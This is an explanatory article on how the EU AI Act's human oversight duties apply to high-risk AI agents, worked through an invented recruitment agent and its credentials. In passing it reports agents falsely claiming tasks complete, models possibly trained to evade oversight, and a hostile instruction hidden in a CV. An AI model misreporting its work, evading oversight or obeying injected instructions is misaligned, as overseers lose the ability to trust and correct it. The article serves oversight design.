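# Human oversight of high-risk AI agents, from first warning to revoked credentials

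## AI agents, their credentials and the EU's high-risk category

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let people watch an AI system, correct it and stop it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. From December 2027, the Act will require that people be able to oversee, override and halt "high-risk" systems, the most strictly regulated category that it permits.

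The same requirement will cover AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. To work in other systems, it proves its identity with credentials, which are keys, tokens or certificates. Revoking a credential means permanently withdrawing it, which cuts the agent off from whatever that credential gave it access to. Article 14 of the Act, which contains the oversight duty, does not mention credentials or any warning before they are revoked. How an organisation gets from the general duty to revoking a credential depends partly on draft standards and official guidance, and partly on engineering choices.

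### What makes a system an agent

A classifier returns a label or a number for its input. For a CV, it might return "suitable" or 0.72. A chatbot returns text. A person has to act on either system's output before anything outside the program changes, whereas an agent's output changes other systems directly.

Most current AI agents run a large language model in a loop. A developer gives the model a goal and a list of tools, describing what each tool does and what inputs it needs. The model then generates a structured request (a "tool call"), for example to send an e-mail with a certain text to a certain address. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and feeds the result back as new input, which the model uses to generate the next request. The loop ends when the model generates a final answer or the software halts it.

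Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe agents as systems that break a goal into sub-tasks, call external tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change the state of outside systems, and adjust the plan in response to results. They regard the tool call as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, from a person confirming every action to a person confirming none. The changes to outside systems matter most for oversight, because a recruiter can ignore a wrong label but can't unsend a rejection that a candidate has already read.

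Suppose a software company sells a recruitment agent and an employer uses it to handle job applications. The agent reads the applications, scores and ranks candidates against the job description, e-mails acknowledgements, invitations and rejections, and books interviews. It performs about 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, or roughly four a minute, where an action is a single tool call such as opening a file, writing a score or sending a message. It holds three credentials, for the applicant database, e-mail and the calendar. The example and its figures are invented, but Nannini and colleagues list nearly the same tasks for recruitment agents in general.

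### How an agent gets access, and loses it

Access to a database or mailbox depends on two checks. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes what the requester may do. Agents usually pass these checks in one of a few ways.

A service account belongs to a piece of software instead of a person and has its own permissions. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request to another program's interface (its API). Anyone who copies the string can use it, and many keys stay valid until somebody replaces them. An access token serves a similar purpose but normally expires, often within an hour or so, and carries a limited list of permissions. Tokens also let a user delegate access to an agent. The user signs in and approves a list of permissions, and an authorisation server then issues a token that lets the agent act on the user's behalf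 without the password. Delegation can make later investigation harder, because the logs may show the user's name for something the agent did unless the system records both the user and the agent.

In the invented example, the agent reaches the applicant database through a service account with an API key. It reaches e-mail and the calendar through access tokens that the head of recruitment has delegated to it.

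Credentials matter because the system that checks them is separate from the model. A language model receives an instruction to stop as text, and it may misinterpret that text, continue with its original goal regardless, or give more weight to a hostile instruction hidden in a CV. Once the employer has withdrawn the agent's e-mail credential and the mail server has stopped accepting it, every request to send a message fails, whatever the model generates. For security, Nannini and colleagues also want the limits on an agent's privileges to sit outside the generative model.

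Revoking a credential has limits too. Blocking an agent's e-mail token leaves its database key working, and the model keeps running. A revoked token may also remain usable for a while, depending on how the receiving system checks it. These details are engineering practice, since the AI Act prescribes no type of credential.

### How the AI Act covers agents without naming them

The EU AI Act has no separate legal category for agents, but an agent meets every part of its definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system, in substance, as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

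The European Commission sets out its position in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from the Service Desk it runs to help companies apply the law. The Commission considers that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model (one capable of many different tasks, such as a large language model) and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. Often one company trains the model and another builds the agent, and their duties differ. The high-risk rules apply to the system, which here is the agent. Separate transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents intended to interact with people, whether or not they are high-risk.

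The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". In April 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). It is therefore fairly clear that the Act applies to agents, but much less clear how particular duties apply to a system that takes four actions a minute.

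### Provider and deployer

The Act assigns most duties to providers and deployers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built such an agent for its own use would be both.

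Roles can also change after a sale. Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last change is easy to make with an agent. An employer that buys a general office agent, gives it credentials for the applicant database and asks it to rank candidates takes on a provider's obligations, even if it hasn't written any code.

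Such an employer would need to know a good deal about a product it did not build. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore requires the original provider to cooperate by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This requirement does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, so the employer could have to meet its duties without the documentation.

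### When an agent is high-risk

A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1) and Annex I, it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo third-party assessment under listed EU product-safety law. Under Article 6(2) and Annex III, it is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

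The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the fullest official interpretation of these rules. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and its page for the guidelines has no adopted version. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a software vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Anyone who relies on a paragraph of the draft should check that it is still in the final text. Even the adopted guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

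Recruitment is the clearest case. Annex III, point 4(a), covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. One European Commission example is a tool that scores applicants and presents a "top 5". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can review and override its rankings, because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. A recruitment system that appreciably influences who gets the job is high-risk even if it does not make the decision.

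Annex III, point 5(b), covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. According to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, a ranking or a label can count as a credit score, and a single system that produces the score and uses it to set a price is in scope. Point 5(b) does not cover personalised marketing offers or the handling of complaints after a loan decision. It also does not cover an agent that assesses only companies, or one that only matches invoices to purchase orders and triggers payments. Two finance agents with the same software and the same access to bank accounts can therefore differ in whether they are high-risk.

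An ordinary coding agent, which writes, tests and deploys software, is normally not high-risk, because Annex III has no entry for software development. Nannini and colleagues list other rules that apply to it, such as the Cyber Resilience Act when its code goes into products with digital elements. Yet a coding agent with the wrong credential can delete a company's customer database. The high-risk category depends on a system's purpose and the people it affects, so it is a poor guide to how much damage an agent's credentials would allow. An organisation that had revocation procedures only for high-risk agents would have none for some of its most powerful agents.

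General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If a provider presents an agent as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. Hogan Lovells calls this a "very significant expansion" that could bring both providers and deployers of agentic systems under the high-risk rules.

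### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system with an Annex III use can still escape the category if it does not materially influence decisions. The provider must show that at least one of four conditions holds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing a text without changing its conclusion.
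- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing documents before an assessment begins.

None of these exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. The provider itself assesses whether its system is exempt, but must document the assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. A provider that misclassifies a system to get around the rules risks a penalty.

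Adding a human approver does not exempt a system from the high-risk category. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. It can count only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished human work. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so it would be odd if promising oversight could remove their high-risk status.

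The draft contains a rule against providers splitting an agent into small, harmless-looking parts. Where the joint outputs of several AI systems materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats the combination as one system, and it does the same for agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph is stricter and denies the exemption to any system that forms part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning purpose. Taken literally, this would deny the exemption to a harmless scheduling tool merely because it belonged to an agent. The wording may be unfinished, since the paragraph also refers back to the wrong passage, one about natural persons. The narrower reading, limited to agents that serve a high-risk purpose, fits better with the rest of the draft, under which procedural functions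 keep the exemption if they are genuinely separable and do not feed the decision.

The invented recruitment agent as a whole is high-risk on either reading. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that only schedules interviews and one that only sends acknowledgement e-mails. The agent does both, but it also ranks candidates, and ranking people by their personal data to judge their suitability is profiling. The oversight duty would therefore cover what the agent does with all three credentials, including the one for the calendar. To keep the bookings outside the high-risk rules, the employer could use a separate scheduling tool, with its own credential, that received only the names of candidates whom a recruiter had already chosen. On the narrower reading, there would be a good case for exempting this tool.

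### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies.

Sources differ on when the amendment passed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The European Parliament and Council's text of the regulation is the better authority. It dates Parliament's position to 16 June, the Council's decision to 29 June and the regulation itself to 8 July 2026. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

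If the software company puts the recruitment agent on the market before 2 December 2027, a transitional rule applies the high-risk duties only if the agent's design changes significantly after that date. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Replacing the agent's language model with a newer one might well qualify. It is harder to say whether gradual changes in behaviour from accumulated memory and feedback would count, and Nannini and colleagues name that boundary as one of the specific compliance problems that agents raise.

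## What the AI Act's human oversight rules require, and from whom

The recruitment agent will come under Article 14, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, once the high-risk rules apply. The Digital Omnibus changed when those rules start to apply but not the wording of Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page on its AI Act Service Desk gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026 and marks no passage as amended.

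The Article does not define its central terms, such as "effectively" and "commensurate". In its draft guidelines on classification, the European Commission announced separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers, which would be the place to define such terms.

### Effective oversight, in proportion to the risk

Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed, including with a suitable user interface, so that natural persons can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The duty concerns design, but whether the design is good enough becomes clear only in use. A screen listing every action of the recruitment agent would be easy to build and, at four lines a minute, slow enough to read, but a recruiter could not tell from the line "candidate 311 scored 0.42" whether the score is fair.

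Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, has written a commentary on the Article. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she organises the requirements around three markers of effectiveness: the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. A recruiter who understands the agent and has the authority to stop it still falls short on working environment if a full day of interviews leaves too little time for oversight.

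The purpose of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, not nuisances such as double-booked meeting rooms. These risks can arise from the system's intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter leaving the agent to send rejections overnight with nobody on duty. Oversight is aimed particularly at what risk managers call residual risk, the risk that persists even though the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity.

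Article 14(3) requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". So an agent that sends job rejections on its own needs stronger controls than one that drafts them for a recruiter to send.

This flexibility is older than the Act. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace it to the European Commission's White Paper of 2020, which gave four examples of oversight:

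- A person approves the output before it takes effect.
- A person reviews the output afterwards and can revise it.
- A person watches the system live and can correct it or switch it off.
- The designers build in limits at which the system hands the decision to a person.

An expert group advising the Commission had already suggested that intensive testing might make up for weaker human supervision. Griesel and Matschak, writing about the draft Act, caution that there is limited room for choosing light measures because every system under this rule is high-risk.

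### What the five abilities mean for a fast agent

Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must make possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", for the people the deployer assigns to oversight. Most of the wording suits a system that shows a person one result at a time, and needs some interpretation to apply to an agent that performs 2,000 actions a day.

Point (a) is about overseers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies. A recruiter who did nothing else for an eight-hour day would have 14.4 seconds for each of the agent's actions, too little to read a CV and compare it with a job description. In practice, monitoring such an agent means watching totals, alerts and samples. Warning signs include a rejection rate that doubles within an hour and an agent that opens the files of people who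 never applied.

The overseer also needs evidence that does not come from the agent. Nannini and colleagues cite a test of deployed agents in which some reported a task as complete when the state of the underlying system showed otherwise. They add that training may have rewarded a model for evading oversight, and that instructing such a model not to do so does not guarantee that it will comply. For the recruitment agent, the mail server's list of sent messages is better evidence than the agent's summary of its morning's work.

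Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output. The text requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency, which is much less than overcoming it. It has in mind above all systems that recommend something to a human decision-maker. With an agent that acts on its own, over-reliance can look different: the overseer leaves it running because nothing went wrong yesterday, or approves a hundred requests in a row without opening one. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly. *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer that expects 200 approvals an hour creates such a context, and no warning label from the software company will change it. (The experiments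 on how well people resist automation bias are a separate matter from what the law requires.)

Point (c) is the ability to interpret the output correctly. A scoring tool's output is a number, while an agent's is a chain of tool calls. For example, an agent may misread a date on a badly scanned CV, score the candidate using that date, and then send a rejection e-mail because of the score. The overseer has to be able to trace that chain for a particular candidate. The European Commission's *Article 13* supports this by requiring enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that may create risks and, when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people.

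Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. How easily they can reverse an action differs greatly among the three credentials. A recruiter can restore an earlier score in the applicant database if the database keeps old values, and can cancel a calendar booking with an apology. A recruiter can also correct a rejection e-mail after it is sent, but the candidate may have accepted another job by then. The ability to override an e-mail is therefore most useful before it is sent. The software company could, for example, hold every rejection in a queue for two hours so that a recruiter could remove some or all of them. Article 14 does not prescribe a queue or a two-hour delay, so both would be engineering choices.

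Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or interrupting it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. In a safe state, the stopped agent leaves no half-finished action that can cause harm. If it takes five minutes to find the one person with the right password, the agent performs about 20 more actions before it stops. An agent that halts after inviting a candidate but before booking the interview leaves someone waiting for an appointment that does not exist. Withdrawing credentials could form part of a "similar procedure", but on its own it would not fix the missing appointment.

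### Why the law does not require approval of every action

Article 14 requires human oversight, but it has no general rule that a person must confirm each step. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties and oversight, correctly says that the Article "does not require that a human be present", only that one be able to override. But an ability to override is of little use if nobody is there to use it, and the deployer has a separate duty to assign people to oversight.

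Nannini and colleagues base the same conclusion on the words "appropriate and proportionate". In their reading, the provider's risk management determines whether people review an action beforehand, during execution or afterwards. An action needs no prior approval if its residual risk is acceptable without it. If an action is irreversible or affects fundamental rights so strongly that the residual risk would be unacceptable, someone must be able to step in before it happens. An agent could therefore open an application without prior approval, but someone would probably have to be able to step in before it sent a rejection. The draft European standard on oversight should eventually make these cases easier to distinguish.

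Requiring a person to approve every action could even make oversight worse. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an organisation that has a person review everything an agent does complies with the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. The claim about compliance is too generous, because the text of Article 14(1) includes the word "effectively". A recruiter who confirms an action every 14 seconds controls very few of the decisions.

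Overseers can also review results in bulk. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* describes a system that decides on salary increases, where the overseers check that the overall pattern keeps to a set level of parity instead of examining individual decisions. A recruiter could similarly compare the agent's rejection rates for men and women. This would reveal a bias that no single file shows, but only after the agent had turned some people down unfairly.

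The person in charge can also set limits before the agent starts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that this person write down rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. One such condition might be that the agent passes on any application that mentions a disability. The agent works within these limits, and the person then checks its records against them and revises the limits for the next round. Baum, Kiener and colleagues match this method to points (a), (c), (d) and (e) of Article 14(4). They leave out point (b), which covers automation bias, but that bias could well affect this method too, since someone who has read fifty unremarkable logs is likely to skim the next one. They present advance limits as a complement to live intervention.

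### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) contains the Act's one requirement that people confirm a result before anyone acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act or make any decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

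The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so Nannini and colleagues go too far in calling it "absolute". Public authorities have strong reasons to use such systems in these areas, so the exception could exclude much of what the rule would otherwise cover.

For other high-risk systems, Article 14(5) matters mostly as a contrast. It requires prior confirmation by a specified number of people for biometric identification, but the legislators wrote no such rule for recruitment or credit scoring. That makes it hard to read a general approval duty into the rest of the Article.

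### How the provider and the deployer share the work

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider to describe all these measures in the instructions for use. The software company would build the stop button and the queue for rejections, and the employer would carry out a rule that a trained recruiter must check the queue twice a day.

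The European Commission's *Article 26*, in a copy from 30 May 2026 that predates the Digital Omnibus, requires deployers to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, and to give them the support they need. The recruiter on duty would lack authority if they had to ask the head of recruitment before stopping the agent. Support would plausibly include time, a deputy to cover holidays, and someone technical to call.

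Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, see a gap between these two sets of duties. They argue that providers must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but that deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". They say that deployers' general duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms.

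Article 26(1) of the AI Act requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions, which must include the oversight measures. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". An employer can therefore choose which recruiter checks the system's queue and when, but this freedom makes little sense unless somebody has to check it. No court has settled whether somebody must, because the duties do not apply until December 2027.

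The main weakness is that the instructions may be vague. If the only instruction is that "a competent person should monitor the system", an employer can comply by doing very little. Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar point about the deployer's monitoring duty, which depends on the instructions. An employer would do well to ask for the exact oversight measures before it signs a contract, including how long a full stop takes and which actions the agent can't undo.

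### Firms that assemble their own agents

Many organisations will license a language model, connect it to their own databases and write the instructions themselves instead of buying a finished agent. Such an organisation is both provider and deployer from the start, whoever trained the model. It must therefore meet Article 14's design requirements and find people to oversee the agent.

Under Article 25, a firm can become the provider of somebody else's system by rebranding, substantially modifying or repurposing it. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original company then stops being the provider of that specific system. The new provider takes on all the provider's duties, including designing the system so that people can oversee it. An employer that became the provider this way would have to show for itself that the software company's stop button works.

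It is unclear how much a deployer can adjust the system before this happens. Baum and colleagues regard it as an open question whether, under their own proposal, an employer that writes the agent's rules has substantially modified the system. A provider could reduce the uncertainty by planning for changes in its initial assessment. Such changes do not count as substantial modifications, and Article 13(3)(c) already requires the instructions to list them. If the software company had assessed the agent with adjustable thresholds and escalation rules, an employer that used those settings would have a good argument that it remained a deployer. The argument would be much weaker if the employer gave the agent a fourth credential, for the payroll system.

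A firm that builds on a bought model also depends on information that only the model's developer has. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough to support hands-on oversight of agents. Article 25(4), as amended, partly addresses this. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. On its face, the article therefore requires a firm that downloads an open model for its recruitment agent to have an agreement with the developer, who may not know that the firm exists.

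A working agent may also rely on a cloud host, a CV-reading service and several connectors from different companies. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that such chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. Oversight therefore requires somebody to know which of these companies can stop which parts of the system.

### When a human sign-off counts under the GDPR

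The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, also bears on the recruiter's role. Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Nannini and colleagues list this article among the rules that recruitment agents trigger. A job rejection likely counts as a significant effect, and the GDPR's recitals mention online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

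The three exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorised by EU or national law, and decisions based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, state their own view and demand that a human intervene.

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can control a system, while Article 22 of the GDPR concerns how an organisation reached a decision about one person. An employer with an excellent stop button could still break the GDPR if the agent rejected a candidate without human involvement and no exception applied. Most of the 2,000 daily actions don't decide anything about a person, so the GDPR rule is relevant to only a fraction of them, including those that matter most to candidates.

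A recruiter could sign off on each rejection, but whether this helps depends on what the recruiter does. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Caitlin Andrews's report for a privacy professionals' association, quotes an adviser who points out that the GDPR already requires a "meaningful" level of involvement. The word comes from guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities, which require more than a token gesture, from a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

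In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay (C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that people could otherwise lose their protection, because the lender would be unable to explain the score and the agency would deny having decided anything.

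For the recruitment agent, the judgment means that having a person at the end of the process does not automatically make the decision a human one. If recruiters almost always reject whoever the agent ranks below a certain line, the ranking may already be the decision. An employer has a much stronger case that a person decided if the recruiter reads the application, has time to disagree and sometimes does. SCHUFA involved a score passed from one company to another, so applying it within a single employer is an inference, though its reasoning about real influence fits that situation well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so an employer should check the current text before relying on the details.

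*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) criticises both laws for not accounting for the range of oversight set-ups, from trivial monitoring through a single human action at the end to involved interaction. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that the likely result is oversight in appearance only.

### Does Article 14 fit agents at all?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) "naively" assumes that overseers can understand an AI system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Agents can work faster than people and in large numbers, sometimes directing other agents, and nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody has specified those events beforehand, which is difficult when an agent faces new situations. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe state to return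 to, and for irreversible actions there may be none. Gardhouse and colleagues add that effective oversight, even where possible, may take so many resources that using an agent is no longer worthwhile.

The law is less strict than part of this objection implies. Article 14(4)(e) provides a stop button for a person to press, and that person need not have listed every possible emergency in advance. Pressing it must bring the system to rest in a "safe state", but need not undo what the system has already done. Point (d) lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as alternatives, so an overseer who can block an e-mail does not also need a way to unsend it.

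The point about understanding is harder to answer. All of Article 14(4) depends on people noticing when something is wrong, and a stop button is no use to someone who doesn't notice. Nannini and colleagues do not address Gardhouse and colleagues, but their argument that the form of oversight follows from the residual risk offers a reply. Where reviewing an action afterwards would leave too much risk, the provider has to add controls that work earlier, such as a confirmation prompt before high-impact actions, an undo function where possible, or limits on the agent's autonomy that the deployer can adjust. A person then needs to understand a proposed rejection while the agent is paused, rather than 2,000 actions as they happen.

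This reply works well for the recruitment agent. Four actions a minute is slow for software, the irreversible actions are easy to name, and a candidate loses little if a rejection arrives two hours later. It works less well for an agent that directs dozens of others and does harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. The reply also depends on the provider being able to estimate the residual risk, which is doubtful for an agent whose behaviour changes with use. Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

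Baum and colleagues reach a similar position through philosophy. They argue that if effective oversight requires advance limits, and present agents cannot meet the conditions that make such limits work, organisations should postpone using those agents until they can. Gardhouse and colleagues treat an agent that nobody can oversee as evidence that the law is ill-suited to agents. It is at least as natural to read Article 14 as keeping that agent off the market, or as requiring its provider to reduce the agent's autonomy. Their point about cost holds on either reading, and that cost gives companies a reason to describe weak oversight as adequate.

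### Who takes the blame

Weak oversight can also harm the overseer. Nannini and colleagues report Fink's concern that this person may become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented. In the podcast that Leiden University summarises, Fink describes civil servants who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them, which she says sets them up to fail. She argues that people are not very good at checking an algorithm's results for accuracy, but they can listen to those affected. A recruiter may add more by hearing a rejected candidate's objection than by glancing at a thousand scores. Fink also warns against using the person in the loop as an excuse to relax other safeguards.

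According to a comment in the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's online publication, a regulator that mandates a task people cannot reliably perform is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". That is not quite accurate for the AI Act, because Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the recruiter personally. An employer that assigns someone without enough time, training or authority has itself failed to comply with Article 26(2). The recruiter could still face consequences under employment law, in a civil claim, or from a manager looking for someone to discipline when things go wrong. The employer can reduce that risk by writing down what the recruiter has to check, how much time there is for it, and which failures are outside the recruiter's control.

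## Choosing which actions a person reviews, and when

An employer has to decide which of the agent's 2,000 daily actions need a person before it can write down what its recruiter has to check. The AI Act requires oversight "commensurate" with the risk but has no procedure for sorting actions. A draft European standard may eventually supply part of one. Until then, employers have to rely on data protection guidance, vendors' engineering advice and their own judgement.

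### Three kinds of oversight in the draft standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting technical standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. One draft, prEN 18229-3, is about human oversight. It is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft's entry at the British standards body BSI. In the example, it is meant more for the software company than for the employer.

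DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition on 7 August 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN sells the full text, but the table of contents is free and has separate headings for retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The headings don't show what the clauses require, but the ordinary meaning of the three terms is clear enough to apply to the recruitment agent.

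In retrospective review, a person examines actions after they have taken effect. A recruiter could open 40 of the day's scores each evening and compare them with the CVs. This takes little effort, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm, so it suits actions that the employer can reverse.

With alert-triggered intervention, software monitors the agent and alerts a person when a preset condition is met, such as the rejection rate doubling within an hour. The recruiter can then spend time on suspicious cases instead of ordinary ones, but a fault that meets no condition goes unnoticed.

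In continuous monitoring, a person follows the system while it runs. This works better for a machine whose faults develop visibly over several minutes than for the recruitment agent, which acts too fast for a person to follow its individual decisions. An employer would probably combine the methods, reviewing alerts during the day and a sample of scores in the evening.

The German comment period closed on 7 October 2026, and by early December there was no public news of the outcome. CEN and CENELEC normally hold a further vote before publishing a standard. Nannini and colleagues report that the two bodies have waived this vote for six badly delayed drafts if the first vote is positive, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Even a published standard has no special legal effect until the EU cites it in its Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard, and those who follow it are presumed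 to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, the standard on quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

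prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging, as the May 2026 draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. Older references to the draft can mislead because the numbering has changed. Nannini and colleagues (April 2026) and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, both place human oversight in Part 1, together with logging and transparency.

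A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, offers general guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024) covers organisations of every type and the whole life of a system. A later draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. An employer could borrow ideas from this guidance, but following it would not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

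### How much time a person has

The draft European standard has a clause headed "Reaction timeframe". Reaction time here means the time between the first detectable sign of a problem and the last moment a person can still prevent the harm. Human intervention can work only if a person can notice the sign, understand it, decide and act within that time.

Suppose the recruitment agent gives a candidate a wrongly low score and sends the rejection e-mail 15 seconds later. The score is the first sign of trouble, which leaves a reaction time of 15 seconds. A recruiter who takes five minutes to notice an alert and four to read the CV needs nine minutes, and will be too late. If the software holds the e-mail for two hours, the recruiter has enough time to stop it.

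The delay only helps if the recruiter checks the queue before it ends, though. With a two-hour hold and two checks a day, a rejection that joins the queue at 10:05, just after the morning check, goes out at 12:05 without anyone having seen it. The employer could schedule checks more often than every two hours, or change the queue so that nothing goes out without approval.

Earlier detection also gives people more time to correct errors. If the software flags a badly scanned CV before the agent scores it, the recruiter can correct a misread date first.

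Another heading in the draft is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". This should rarely be a problem in recruitment, since a delayed e-mail does little damage. But an agent that balances an electricity grid may have to act within seconds, and holding its actions for approval could cause a blackout. People can still set limits for such an agent in advance, install an automatic cut-off and review its work afterwards. The heading doesn't show whether the standard will accept these substitutes, or on what conditions. The answer matters for the objection by Gardhouse and colleagues that the AI Act assumes more real-time control over agents than people have.

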